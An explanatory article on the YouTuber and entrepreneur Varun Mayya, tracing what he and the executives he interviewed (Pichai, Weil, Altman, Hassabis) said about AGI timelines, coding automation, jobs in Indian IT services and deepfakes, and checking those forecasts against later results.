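# Varun Mayya on AGI timelines and the pace of frontier AI progress

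## Who Varun Mayya is and what he said about AI up to 2024

Varun Mayya is an Indian entrepreneur and YouTuber who explains AI news to an audience of millions. He runs the media and AI company Aeos with his wife, Achina Mayya, and co-hosts the YouTube channel Overpowered with the comedian Tanmay Bhat. Since 2024 he has interviewed Sundar Pichai of Google, Kevin Weil and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Much of what his viewers hear about the speed of AI therefore comes from the companies that build it, and it is difficult to tell his views from theirs.

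Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such a system will arrive. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that builds the most capable AI models. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

People in the industry disagree about what AGI means, and a timeline means little without a definition because the dates depend on it. Hassabis set a high bar in the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of an event that Mayya moderated, where he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether its new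 model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### From Avalon to Aeos

Mayya started coding at 11 and designed a video game at 13, according to a profile and interview by the Indian entertainment site MissMalini. At Manipal Institute of Technology, he sold T-shirts and freelanced online. He then turned to the start-up Jobspire and raised venture capital at 20. His next projects were the Avalon ventures, including Avalon Meta, an education company that ran its campus on the chat platform Discord, and Scenes, a gathering place for online communities. Scenes dates to August 2021, according to Product Hunt's *Varun Mayya* page. He also co-wrote *Pyjama Profit*, a guide to freelancing.

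In an undated MissMalini interview from the Avalon years, Mayya was asked about education and said that "people in the future will be better at asking questions than answering them". He was talking about colleges and search engines, though the remark now reads like one about chatbots.

The best source on Aeos is Mayya's own essay *Our 2024*, published in his newsletter in early 2025. By then the company had more than 300 full-time employees and no outside investors, and earned most of its revenue from other businesses. One subsidiary, YAAS, makes videos for client companies. Another, Labs, builds AI tools and campaigns. Labs put users' faces on a police officer in a series trailer for Amazon Prime, and built a prototype for Godrej Properties that interviews job applicants by voice and scores them. Mayya also lists Overpowered among the channels Aeos owns. He and his wife had built all this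 in what he calls relative stealth, which may be why Benzinga (2024) still introduced him that May as the CEO and founder of Avalon Labs.

Mayya has a business interest in AI tools. Aeos sells services that depend on them, and he writes that lower costs from generative AI are probably what allowed the company to grow without investors. His work as a creator also gets him early access to new models, which he describes as a big advantage over competitors.

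The audience figures are large but measure different things. MissMalini reported that he had just over 100,000 Instagram followers and 40,000 YouTube subscribers. According to *Our 2024*, the channels Aeos owns had about 7 million followers and subscribers in total by early 2025, up from fewer than 500,000 two years before, and his own account drew 60 to 100 million views a month. Including clients' channels, the total for December 2024 was more than 400 million English-language views. The biography from his publisher, Penguin's *Varun Mayya*, says the couple's Instagram and YouTube channels get over 100 million views a month. These larger figures all come from Mayya or his publisher. CreatorDB's *Thevarunmayya* (2026) counted 1,287,032 Instagram followers on 17 November 2026.

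### How the short videos are made

In January 2026, the Indian business site YourStory described Mayya's production process. Mayya adds his take to a news item, and writers turn the two into a script. Software reads the script aloud in a clone of his voice, and a digital avatar of him presents it on screen. The team can publish within minutes.

*Our 2024* dates the team's first experiments with this method to February 2023, when they used Wav2Lip, a program that matches the lips of a person in a video to a separate soundtrack. Mayya recalls that other creators ridiculed the idea that people would watch an AI presenter. Two years later his channel relied on one, two colleagues looked after it, and he said that his content had been "mostly automated for a long time".

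When the avatar says something about AGI in a short video, the opinion is Mayya's but the wording is often his writers'. This matters when quoting his timelines, because "could arrive by" and "will arrive by" are different forecasts, and a writer with only minutes to work may not have chosen between them carefully. The underlying claim may not be Mayya's either. When he repeats a claim from a lab, or draws one out of its staff in an interview, his decision to feature it shows that he found it newsworthy, but not that he believes it.

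Mayya advises creators to simplify so they reach more people. This is sensible, but simplifying a script usually removes definitions and hedges first, and an AGI forecast depends heavily on both. His newsletter and unscripted conversations are therefore better evidence of his views than his short videos, even though they have a much smaller audience.

### Early tools, early warnings

Mayya writes that his team understood "pretty much on day one" that AI would disrupt content creation, after trying GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and DALL-E 2, its image generator. Product Hunt dates his product God In A Box, which let people chat with GPT-3.5 on WhatsApp, to December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. AlphaCTR, which generated video thumbnails, followed in June 2023.

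Mayya was talking about jobs in public by then. On 13 February 2023 the podcast The Inspiring Talk released a 39-minute episode with him titled *SCARY Future with AI and How to Save our Jobs*. In the description, the host, Bijay Gautam, promises to explain how AI is taking over jobs and which skills will matter, warns listeners that the episode might scare them, and calls Mayya "bullish about AI and how it will change the world". This is evidence of how Mayya came across to a sympathetic interviewer, but Gautam gives no dates, and "bullish" is compatible with almost any timeline.

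A year or so later he was a guest on The Neon Show, a podcast for founders, in the episode *Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss*. The page is undated, but the episode is probably from spring 2024, because its chapters cover Sora, the video generator that OpenAI previewed in February 2024, and the US Justice Department's case against Apple, filed that March. The chapter on which sectors AI will hit hardest runs more than eight minutes, compared with under five on whether AI will replace creators and about three and a half on Sora. There is also a short chapter on which AI stocks Mayya invests in. No chapter title mentions AGI or a date for it, though either could have come up in the conversation. Late in 2024 he discussed avatars and deepfakes on The BarberShop with Shantanu, in the episode *How AI and Deepfakes are changing Content Creation for Modern Businesses*. Its description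 again concerns AI's effect on a trade he knows.

For predictions in his own words, *Our 2024* is the place to look, and it contains several:

- Business software will shrink to a chat box over time, because executives dislike platforms with a hundred options.
- Technology will become a commodity, and media companies will "shortly" overtake technology companies in status.
- Job interviews "aren't getting automated anytime soon". He wrote this about the Godrej prototype, which conducts interviews but leaves a human in the process.
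- Aeos may pass 1,000 employees within about 18 months, though he hopes that better video technology will make so many people unnecessary.

These forecasts are about how quickly AI will change a business, and they don't mention AGI. The last two are the most informative, because someone who expected machines to match people at all intellectual work within a year or two would probably not plan to triple the staff or reassure readers about interviews. A hiring plan is weak evidence of his views, though, since founders plan for growth whatever they believe. Still, in this essay Mayya expects AI to change costs and job descriptions quickly while leaving plenty of people at work in the meantime.

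### The Pichai interview

In May 2024 Mayya interviewed Sundar Pichai at Google's annual developer conference, I/O, in a video that ran for about ten minutes. Its best-known exchange is about engineering jobs. Mayya described the industry that coaches young Indians for interviews at Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google (FAANG), and asked how future engineers could get out of the "competitive exam" mindset. According to Social Nation's *Sundar Pichai In Conversation With Varun Mayya On AI*, Pichai replied that real success comes from deeper understanding. He illustrated the point with a scene from the Hindi film *3 Idiots* about the difference between reciting the definition of a motor and knowing what a motor is. He added that engineers who understand the technology can "transition".

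This claim is secondhand, and it is a convenient one for the head of Google to make. It assumes that engineers will have something to transition to. Neither Social Nation nor Benzinga reports that Mayya challenged it, although he could have cited the job losses that Gautam had advertised a year earlier.

He also asked about wrapper start-ups, companies whose product is a layer on top of somebody else's model. Benzinga quotes his Instagram post advertising the question, but neither outlet gives Pichai's answer. The question bears on the pace of progress because the faster the underlying models improve, the sooner a lab can build a wrapper's one useful feature into its own product. Mayya also had a stake in the question, since God In A Box was a wrapper, and in *Our 2024* he calls his own avatar-run account probably one of India's largest. By then he had decided to stop selling tools for five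 or ten dollars, a business he describes as "a race to zero", and to charge companies for finished work using whichever model did it best.

According to Social Nation's summary, the rest of the conversation covered India's position in AI, creative uses of the technology, and how Google had handled racial inaccuracies in historical characters. Nothing in the summary is about AGI, its timing or misalignment.

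### "Agents are finally here"

At the same conference Google demonstrated Project Astra, an assistant that can talk about what a phone's camera shows. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.) Mayya responded with a post that, as quoted by an aggregator, said "Agents are finally here". It is one of his few short, datable statements about AI progress from this period.

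An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Mayya's post used Google's own term. The company's 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, refers to "our AI agents" when it describes how they sound. But Mayya's "finally here" went further than the announcement. Google wrote that it was "easy to envision a future" in which people had an expert assistant by their side, on a phone or in glasses, and promised that some of the capabilities would reach its products later that year.

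Progress after that was slower than "here" suggests. In December 2024 Google launched Astra alongside Mariner, which could take over a browser and fill a shopping cart, but only a small pool of users had access to either, according to *Agents of Change* in the magazine Open. Mariner fits the definition of an agent better than Astra, which mostly watched and answered. Some of Astra's abilities, such as screen sharing and video understanding, reached ordinary users through Google's Gemini Live, but Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page still called Astra a "research prototype" in April 2026.

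Hassabis gave a technical reason for caution in February 2026, when an audience member asked him about memory at an Indian Institute of Science event that Mayya moderated. A model works from a context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, measured in small units called tokens. Hassabis compared this to human working memory. He said Astra could record perhaps 20 minutes of video, or about a million tokens, but that 20 minutes is not a lot of time and that finding anything in the recording takes a lot of computation because the system has to look through all of it. At the same rate, an eight-hour working day would take about 24 million tokens. People get by with far less because they keep the moments that matter and drop the rest, and Hassabis suggested that AI systems may be missing a way to forget.

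Mayya immediately followed up by asking whether language models have an equivalent of the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps mark emotional memories as worth keeping. "Not at the moment", Hassabis said.

None of this makes the 2024 post false, and Mayya had the direction right. An assistant with 20 minutes of memory can still be useful, and by September 2026 Axios was describing agents that were moving closer to doing complex professional work on their own. But Mayya announced as an arrival what Google had presented as a prospect, at a time when almost nobody could use the product. His post is a single enthusiastic line about a product demonstration. It gives no date and doesn't mention AGI, so it would be a mistake to infer a timeline from it.

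## 2025: OpenAI executives' forecasts on his channels

In the spring of 2025, Mayya interviewed Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, a few weeks apart. He asked both when AI would fully automate coding. Their answers contain the most specific dates in the written coverage of his interviews that year. The dates are OpenAI's forecasts, not Mayya's, and they concern programming rather than AGI.

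### Kevin Weil on Overpowered

Mayya and Bhat interviewed Weil for about 50 minutes. The video was out by 16 March 2025, the date of Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* (2025). They discussed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released on 27 February, so they probably recorded the interview in early March.

Mayya asked Weil for a realistic timeline for fully automating functional code, citing a forecast he credited to Anthropic of 99% automation by 2027. "At the rate we're going, I would be surprised if it's 2027," Weil answered, and said he expected it sooner. According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, he argued that good code takes reasoning, so coding would improve as reasoning models did.

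Developers train a reasoning model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long chain of steps, and training makes it more likely to produce chains that end in a correct answer. Programming suits this method because a computer can grade a program in seconds by running it against a set of tests. Weil therefore had good grounds to expect fast progress on any coding task that comes with tests.

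He supported the forecast by citing how OpenAI's models ranked in competitive programming, where contestants race to solve set problems. He said o1-preview ranked about millionth in the world, o1 was in the top thousand, and the unreleased o3 was 175th. The successors that OpenAI was starting to train were already better. OpenAI released o3 a month later, on 16 April, along with a smaller model and an open-source coding agent (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*).

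These ranks are a rough guide. Weil put the millionth place in the top 2 or 3% because the world has 30 to 40 million programmers, but most of them have never entered a contest and so have no rank. The step from 1,000th to 175th also looks far smaller than the step from 1,000,000th to 1,000th, but it may well have been harder.

Weil then made his best-known prediction, that in 2025 AI would become better than humans at competitive coding "forever". He compared this to computers passing people at multiplication and chess, but added the qualifier "at least by competitive coding benchmarks". He also expected people to keep deciding which problems were worth solving, and to become managers of "AI employees" that do much of the basic work.

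The video's title, *OpenAI CPO Reveals Coding Will Be Automated THIS YEAR*, includes neither qualification. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted it with what appears to be the channel's own description, which calls this a "shocking prediction". Weil had forecast that AI would automate functional code before 2027 and that it would beat people at coding contests in 2025. The title combines the subject of the first forecast with the date of the second.

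Mayya asked Weil, an OpenAI executive, about a forecast that Mayya attributed to Anthropic. Weil gave a shorter timeline, and whoever wrote the video's title shortened it again. Both had an incentive to do so. An OpenAI executive has little to gain from telling a large Indian audience that Anthropic expects faster progress than OpenAI does, and a YouTube channel needs clicks. The written accounts don't give Mayya's own estimate, and neither Business Today nor Outlook Business quotes him agreeing or disagreeing with Weil. The closest thing to a reaction is the word "shocking", which he may not have written.

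### The 99% figure and Anthropic's own forecasts

Outlook Business gives no source for the 99% figure. It does quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI was three to six months from writing 90% of code, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Fore (2025) reported on 13 March, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, that Amodei had made the prediction that week. On that timeline, AI would reach 90% of code between June and September 2025, and might be writing nearly all of it by March 2026.

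Amodei's dates are considerably earlier than 2027. If Mayya had cited them to Weil, Weil's answer of "sooner than 2027" would have sounded like agreement, or even caution. It sounded bold only in comparison with the 99% figure. Mayya may have recorded the interview before Amodei spoke, or he may have had another Anthropic statement in mind.

The two forecasts may also measure different things. The share of code that AI writes is measured in lines, so it could reach 90% while programmers still specify and check every line. "Fully automated" suggests that programmers would no longer need to do that work.

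Anthropic had published a forecast of much greater capabilities for about the same date. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as a forecast of AGI. Its author was sceptical of the forecast and knew of no other official one from an AI company.

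The chapter list that Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted doesn't show whether Mayya or Bhat asked the OpenAI executive about a forecast like that, though it would have been a natural question. The chapter on coding automation runs for nearly six minutes, the one on billion-dollar start-up ideas for about five and a half, and the one on the timeline for GPT-5 lasts 33 seconds. No chapter title mentions AGI, safety or misalignment, though any of them could have come up in passing.

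### Sam Altman, a few weeks later

The fullest written account of the Altman interview is Sharma's (2025) summary, *11 Insights from Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, which the training company Analytics Vidhya published on 7 April. Sharma quotes short extracts from Altman's answers and paraphrases only a few of Mayya's questions, so the summary could easily have left out any objections Mayya raised.

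When asked for a timeline for fully automated coding, Altman said he was more interested in when coders would become ten times as productive, which he thought could happen "this year or next". Developers were already reporting that AI tools made them two to three times as efficient.

Making programmers ten times as productive may be harder than having AI write all their code, though it sounds more modest. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and the other half working out what to build, reviewing other people's changes and talking to clients. A tool that wrote all the code instantly would only double that programmer's output. If writing code took two-thirds of the week, the same tool would triple it. A tenfold gain would require AI to remove nine-tenths of the time the whole job takes, including most of the parts that aren't coding. Altman's forecast could therefore fail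 even if AI wrote all code.

Mayya also asked what automated coding would do to India's IT services industry, which Sharma values at $250 billion. Altman was optimistic, saying "The world wants way more software" and citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using something more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

This can happen if demand grows enough. If programmers become ten times as productive, the world needs twice as many of them if it buys twenty times as much software, but half as many if it buys five times as much. Altman gave no figure for demand in the extracts Sharma quotes. More demand for software also doesn't guarantee more work for Indian contractors. Weil had looked forward to a world in which people "don't need to be an engineer to create software", and in that world the clients of IT services companies could create their own. Mayya has said elsewhere that he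 worries about the industry, but Sharma doesn't record him making this objection.

Mayya also raised wrapper start-ups with Altman, as he had with Pichai a year earlier. Altman replied that people used to dismiss companies as wrappers on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, and that some of today's wrappers are "building real value". That is encouraging for founders, though OpenAI earns money when they build on its models. Altman also said that if he were stuck at a slow-moving company, he would "probably leave".

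Altman's remark most relevant to AGI was that, looking back, AI had not transformed society in the science-fiction way he once imagined. He called it a "crazy powerful tool" and said he was happy that "life goes on mostly the same". Three months earlier, he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The two statements are compatible, because one describes the present and the other a plan, but an interviewer interested in timelines could have asked how long life would go on mostly the same. None of Sharma's eleven points mentions AGI.

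Mayya works mostly in video, and the written coverage from 2025 includes his questions but not his opinions of that year's models. He raised full automation in both interviews, so he evidently thought it was a real possibility, but his questions don't show what date he would have predicted. In *Our 2024*, written early in 2025, he was planning to hire hundreds of people.

### Did AI pass human programmers in 2025?

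Weil was nearly right about contests. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved 11. It faced the same hidden tests, time limits and memory limits as the students, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. An OpenAI research lead said on The Neuron's podcast episode *How OpenAI Beat Every Human Team at the World's Hardest Coding Competition* (2025) that the system combined GPT-5 with experimental reasoning models.

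However, university students are not the best competitive programmers in the world. The Algorithmic Bridge noted that at least a few dozen people still ranked above the top models on Codeforces, a contest site that rates its users. That July, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the heuristic division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task. The model led for most of the ten hours and finished second. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithmic division, which requires exact solutions to mathematical problems.

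Judged strictly, the forecast was therefore wrong on 31 December 2025. OpenAI won both divisions at AtCoder in July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithmic division, the system solved all five problems, including two that defeated all 12 human finalists. According to Understanding AI, this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning such a contest against the best models. Weil looks right about "forever", but his date was about seven months early.

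### Did AI automate coding?

Winning contests didn't answer Mayya's question. A contest problem comes with a precise statement and tests that determine whether an answer is correct. A professional programmer often has to find out what the client wants, change old code without breaking it, and persuade a colleague to accept the result. No automatic test covers all of that, so the training method that produced Weil's rankings has less feedback to use.

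Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher who helped build these systems, made much the same point in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) when discussing why a gold-medal result at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, "didn't change the world". Part of his explanation was that this kind of training doesn't generalise beyond the sort of problem a model has practised on.

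OpenAI responded by widening the practice. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of that team describe training a model beyond competitive programming to handle real software work. The resulting agent, Codex, came out in May 2025. It could work alone for up to 30 minutes and return a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that other programmers can review. Altman had described an agent of this kind to Mayya only weeks earlier, so that part of his forecast came true quickly, though he presumably knew Codex was coming.

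Amodei's 90% forecast was supposed to come true by September 2025 at the latest. By October, Amodei was reportedly saying that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic. That month, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Its author charitably read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic, and still didn't think it had come true.

*Coding Is Solved. Now What?* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025. He was submitting 10 to 30 pull requests a day, all written by Claude Code, and called coding "largely solved". This fits Amodei's twelve-month forecast well, although Cherny, as the tool's creator, is not a typical user.

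Cherny also forecast that by the end of 2026 everybody would be writing code and doing a product manager's job, and the job title of software engineer would start to disappear, as Fortune (2026) reported that February. Weil, too, came to see 2025 as the turning point for programming, and in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, he predicted that research would be next.

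There is less evidence on Altman's tenfold figure. In 2026 he told Axios that current models were perhaps making coders two or three times as productive, according to an AI-generated news item by Smith, in *Sam Altman*. That is the same multiple he had said developers were already reporting in April 2025. Models have improved since that interview, and a chief executive's guess is an unreliable measurement that could be too high or too low. But at that point even Altman didn't think coders had become ten times as productive. One possible explanation is that AI has taken over most of the typing, which fills only part of the working week, while people still do much of the rest of the job.

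His argument about demand has held up better so far. Hiring of software engineers "remains strong", according to *There will be no AI jobpocalypse*, a letter on the website of the training company DeepLearning.AI. The letter refers to software engineers in general, so it doesn't show that Indian IT services are safe. In September 2026 Altman told Axios (2026) that he used to find would-be founders with an idea and no technical skill ridiculous, but that they could now develop their ideas faster than ever. That is close to what Weil had hoped for on Overpowered.

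### What 2027 will decide

Weil's forecast of "sooner" than 2027 and Altman's of "this year or next" both expire on 31 December 2026. The forecast that Mayya credited to Anthropic may extend to the end of 2027, since "by 2027" can mean before the year starts or before it ends.

The result will depend on what counts as automation. If it means the share of code that AI writes, Cherny has already passed 99%, but it is unclear how many ordinary companies will follow. If it means turning a request into a working product with nobody specifying, checking or correcting the software, Cherny's own prediction that everyone will be a product manager weighs against it, because people would still decide what to build. The question that Outlook Business attributes to Mayya, about when functional code might be fully automated, could refer to either.

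## 2026: His conversation with Demis Hassabis, and what he has said about risk

On 17 February 2026 Mayya moderated a public conversation between Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science. The institute's transcript gives Mayya's questions in full, including his asides about himself.

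### "Waiting for AGI"

Mayya raised the subject of AGI himself. He told the audience that he grew up reading Isaac Asimov's science fiction and believed, long before the current wave of AI, that AGI would come one day. When Google's Gemini and other models came out, he thought, "This feels like AGI!" He then found himself insisting that a real AGI would have to do more. His username on X, "waiting for AGI", is a joke about this, though he admitted that nobody else gets it, according to the Indian Institute of Science transcript.

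This describes an attitude and gives no date, since "one day" fits any timeline. The username implies that in February 2026 he didn't think AGI had arrived, but he never says how much longer he expects to wait.

The story also shows that Mayya's standard for AGI has changed at least once. He may have had a good reason. A chatbot that writes fluently can seem generally intelligent until it fails to run a month-long project, which reveals a requirement nobody had thought to state. Or the early models may have stopped feeling new. It is hard to tell which, because he doesn't say what ability he decided was missing. If he ever announces that AGI is here, it will be worth asking what he means by it.

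Mayya had asked Kevin Weil and Sam Altman when AI would automate coding. He instead asked Hassabis which capability would make him say, "That's AGI!"

### Hassabis's test

"My definition of AGI has never changed," Hassabis replied. He wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

Hassabis then said that current systems were not good at true creativity, long-term planning or continual learning (learning from new experience after training). They were also inconsistent. A model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail a fairly simple problem if it was worded in a certain way. He called this "jagged intelligence" and said that a true general intelligence shouldn't have it.

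He proposed training a system only on knowledge from before about 1911 and testing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. (The transcript misprints the year of the theory as 1950. Einstein completed it in 1915.) The system would have some clues, because by 1911 Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations for how matter produces that curvature. Examiners could check those equations against Mercury's orbit.

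This test is appealing because the model couldn't have read the answer, but it would be difficult to run. One misdated document could reveal the theory. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a large model, so a failure might show only that the model had too little to learn from.

The test also fits Hassabis's definition poorly. Nearly every human would fail it, and a system that passed might still be unable to learn an ordinary job by doing it. A system could also take over a large share of office work without producing a theory like Einstein's, so Mayya's viewers could feel most of the economic effects of AI before Hassabis would say AGI had arrived.

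Results from later in 2026 have narrowed some of the gaps he listed. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That took sustained work as well as ingenuity, although a mathematician disputes how much of the method was OpenAI's own. Rangarajan had already told Mayya that progress in mathematics would surprise people, because a mathematical statement can be proved right or wrong.

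But people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem. Earlier in the conversation, Mayya had asked how scientists develop taste. Hassabis said that a real discovery requires asking the right question and forming your own hypothesis, and that taste was probably the hardest thing for a machine to copy. His relativity test is partly a test of taste.

AI models are also still inconsistent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Neither result shows that a model can keep learning after its training ends.

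### How long is "a few years"?

Hassabis said that a system able to pass his test was "still a few years away". Mayya didn't ask how many years, and turned to Rangarajan, who called himself a consumer of AI and deferred to Hassabis, but added that AGI would probably happen sometime. Rangarajan tells students and faculty that they needn't worry about it, because today's tools are already good enough to speed up their research.

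Hassabis was more specific elsewhere. In connection with India's AI summit, he said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*. Counting from early 2026, that means 2031 to 2034, later than many listeners would take "a few years" to mean. By May he predicted that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, which would be 2030 at the latest. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked this prediction to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach.

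His timeline may have shortened over those three months, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because a person can believe that AGI could arrive within four years and still think that six is more likely. His tone did change. In February he let Rangarajan's advice not to worry pass without comment. At Google's developer conference in May, he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and that society had only a few years left to prepare.

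The estimate of "a few years" at the February event was Hassabis's, and Mayya neither endorsed nor questioned it. Mayya next asked how Hassabis balances Google's need to make money against DeepMind's research. Hassabis said about half the team works on immediate priorities and the rest on ideas that may take 18 months, two years or more to deliver. He also described building models like Gemini as part of "the shortest path to AGI". If he is right, commercial pressure may bring AGI closer, because much of the work that earns Google money also advances the research.

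### A deadline for a video game

Mayya said more about his own sense of pace when he brought up video games with Hassabis, who began his career as a game developer. Mayya is making a game without outside investors. He described seeing Genie, a Google DeepMind model that turns a typed description into a world the user can move around in, and deciding within about five seconds that he needed to use it. After trying it, he consoled himself that it couldn't tell a story yet. Then he wondered, "How long do I have left?" and by what date he should release his game.

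He was joking, but few of his recorded remarks come closer to a personal forecast. He expected the model to improve enough to threaten a product he was still building, and he thought this might happen soon enough to affect his release date. He asked Hassabis about the next three to four years, which gives a rough idea of the period he had in mind. His remark concerns only the games industry, and a model could become very good at making games without being anywhere near AGI.

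Hassabis answered that Genie 3 could keep a world coherent for only a minute, and that he expected to extend that over the next four to five years. He expected AI tools for making graphics and 3D models to improve sooner, and thought they might be "pretty amazing" within a year or two. Turning a world that a player can wander through into a fun game would still take game design. He hoped that cheaper prototypes would let small teams try unusual ideas again, as they could when he was in the industry in the early 1990s.

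This is also Mayya's clearest comment on a new AI model in the 2026 transcript. He reacted to the model as both a customer and a competitor, much as he had when discussing wrapper start-ups in 2024.

### "I have a worry"

Mayya later raised what he called a personal worry. More than $200 billion of India's exports are IT services, and he had recently read a post that reduced them to "XYZ amount of tokens", apparently the amount of text a model would process to do the same work. India's software engineers are "good, but not great", he said, and some of the great ones go abroad. Those who stay are competing with models that keep improving. He asked what advice Hassabis had for them.

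He had asked Altman a similar question a year earlier, but the written account of that interview doesn't show what Mayya himself thought. This time he says he is worried and explains why. He gives no date or estimate of job losses, though he speaks of the competition as already under way.

Hassabis told engineers to "lean into these AI tools" and become extremely good at using them. He thought one engineer could then perhaps do ten times as much, and people could found start-ups that weren't possible before. He also thought AI would in some ways level the playing field, because nearly everyone has access to the same tools.

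That is good advice for an individual but a weaker answer for an export industry. Indian firms sell programming to foreign clients partly because it costs less in India, and a level playing field would reduce that advantage.

Mayya pressed Hassabis once, asking whether the higher-level version of the job meant that "you just prompt the thing". He said many Indian engineers now feel that they are writing in English and that programming "doesn't feel like the craft anymore". "Maybe there'll be a different sort of craft," Hassabis replied, adding that "we are not there yet". Hassabis had started out writing games in assembly language, which gives the processor instructions almost one at a time, and later moved to C and C++. Each new language let programmers leave more detail to the machine, and he suggested that English could be the next step.

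The history is accurate, and easier languages did open programming to more people. But a C programmer still had to specify what the program should do in every case. A model given two sentences of English makes most of those decisions itself, and they are a large part of what a client pays a programmer for. "Not there yet" was also debatable by February 2026, when Boris Cherny of Anthropic had gone about three months without editing code by hand.

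Hassabis finished by saying that taste would increasingly set people apart. Earlier he had said that taste separates great scientists from good ones. Mayya was worried about engineers who are good but not great, so this advice offers the least to the people he had asked about. Mayya did not point this out and moved on to his last question.

### Jobs, deepfakes and faulty models

Mayya discusses the risks of AI mostly as harms his viewers might face. He talks most often about job losses, from the 2023 podcast about saving jobs to his question about IT services. He doesn't always approach the subject with alarm. In a short video, probably from May 2026, he compared the way AI systems learn with the way people do. Hopkins writes in *AI Is Quietly Becoming A Blueprint For Human Learning* that the video sets aside the question of whether AI will replace people and recommends that they learn as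 AI does, through feedback, repeated attempts and a willingness to drop old assumptions.

Hopkins quotes nothing from the video, so some details of the argument may be his own. He contrasts people, who resist changing their minds, with AI systems that revise themselves continuously. That is true of a model during training, but once training ends it mostly stops learning from experience, a gap Hassabis had described to Mayya that February. The argument may still be sound career advice, though an engineer who learns quickly can lose a contract to a cheaper AI system.

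Mayya is more direct about deepfakes, which are fake audio or video that imitates a real person. An undated TelecomLive item, *Tech influencer warns about rapidly advancing AI tools*, quotes him warning that scams are "only going to get more creative" when the technology works in real time and produces fakes faster. He also said it was becoming harder to tell real media from fake.

He was right to single out real-time generation. A recorded fake can't answer questions, so a suspicious relative can expose it by calling back and asking about something only the family knows. A live fake can hold a conversation, and it can stall or change the subject when asked a question it can't answer. His warning is an undated forecast about the pace of AI.

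Mayya knows the technology well because his business depends on it. His channel uses a digital copy of his face and voice, and his company put users' faces into a trailer for Amazon Prime. The people in these videos are taking part, whereas a scammer uses someone else's face to deceive. But his followers are used to seeing an artificial Varun Mayya, so they would be less likely to recognize a scam video of him by an unnatural voice or a stiff face.

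Mayya has also discussed unreliable models. His 2024 episode of The Neon Show has a chapter called "Unreliability of AI: Gemini's Racial Profiling Case In India", which runs for more than five minutes, slightly longer than the chapter on whether AI will replace creators. The title shows the topic but not his opinion. He returned to Gemini's failures that May in his interview with Sundar Pichai, which covered the racial inaccuracies in its pictures of historical characters. At the institute in 2026, Hassabis brought up unreliability himself, and Mayya didn't ask what it might mean for people who depend on these systems.

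### Misalignment

Mayya didn't ask Hassabis about misalignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. A model that draws the wrong people is defective, but it isn't necessarily misaligned, because it may not be pursuing any aim of its own.

Mayya came closest to discussing risk with Hassabis when he mentioned the film *Transcendence*. Hassabis had said that robotics might have its breakout moment in the next two to three years, and that he was excited about automated laboratories. "Very cool!" Mayya replied, and said the film had given him a glimpse of this, because its AI gets "a couple of hands" and then "keeps improving itself". He then invited questions from the audience.

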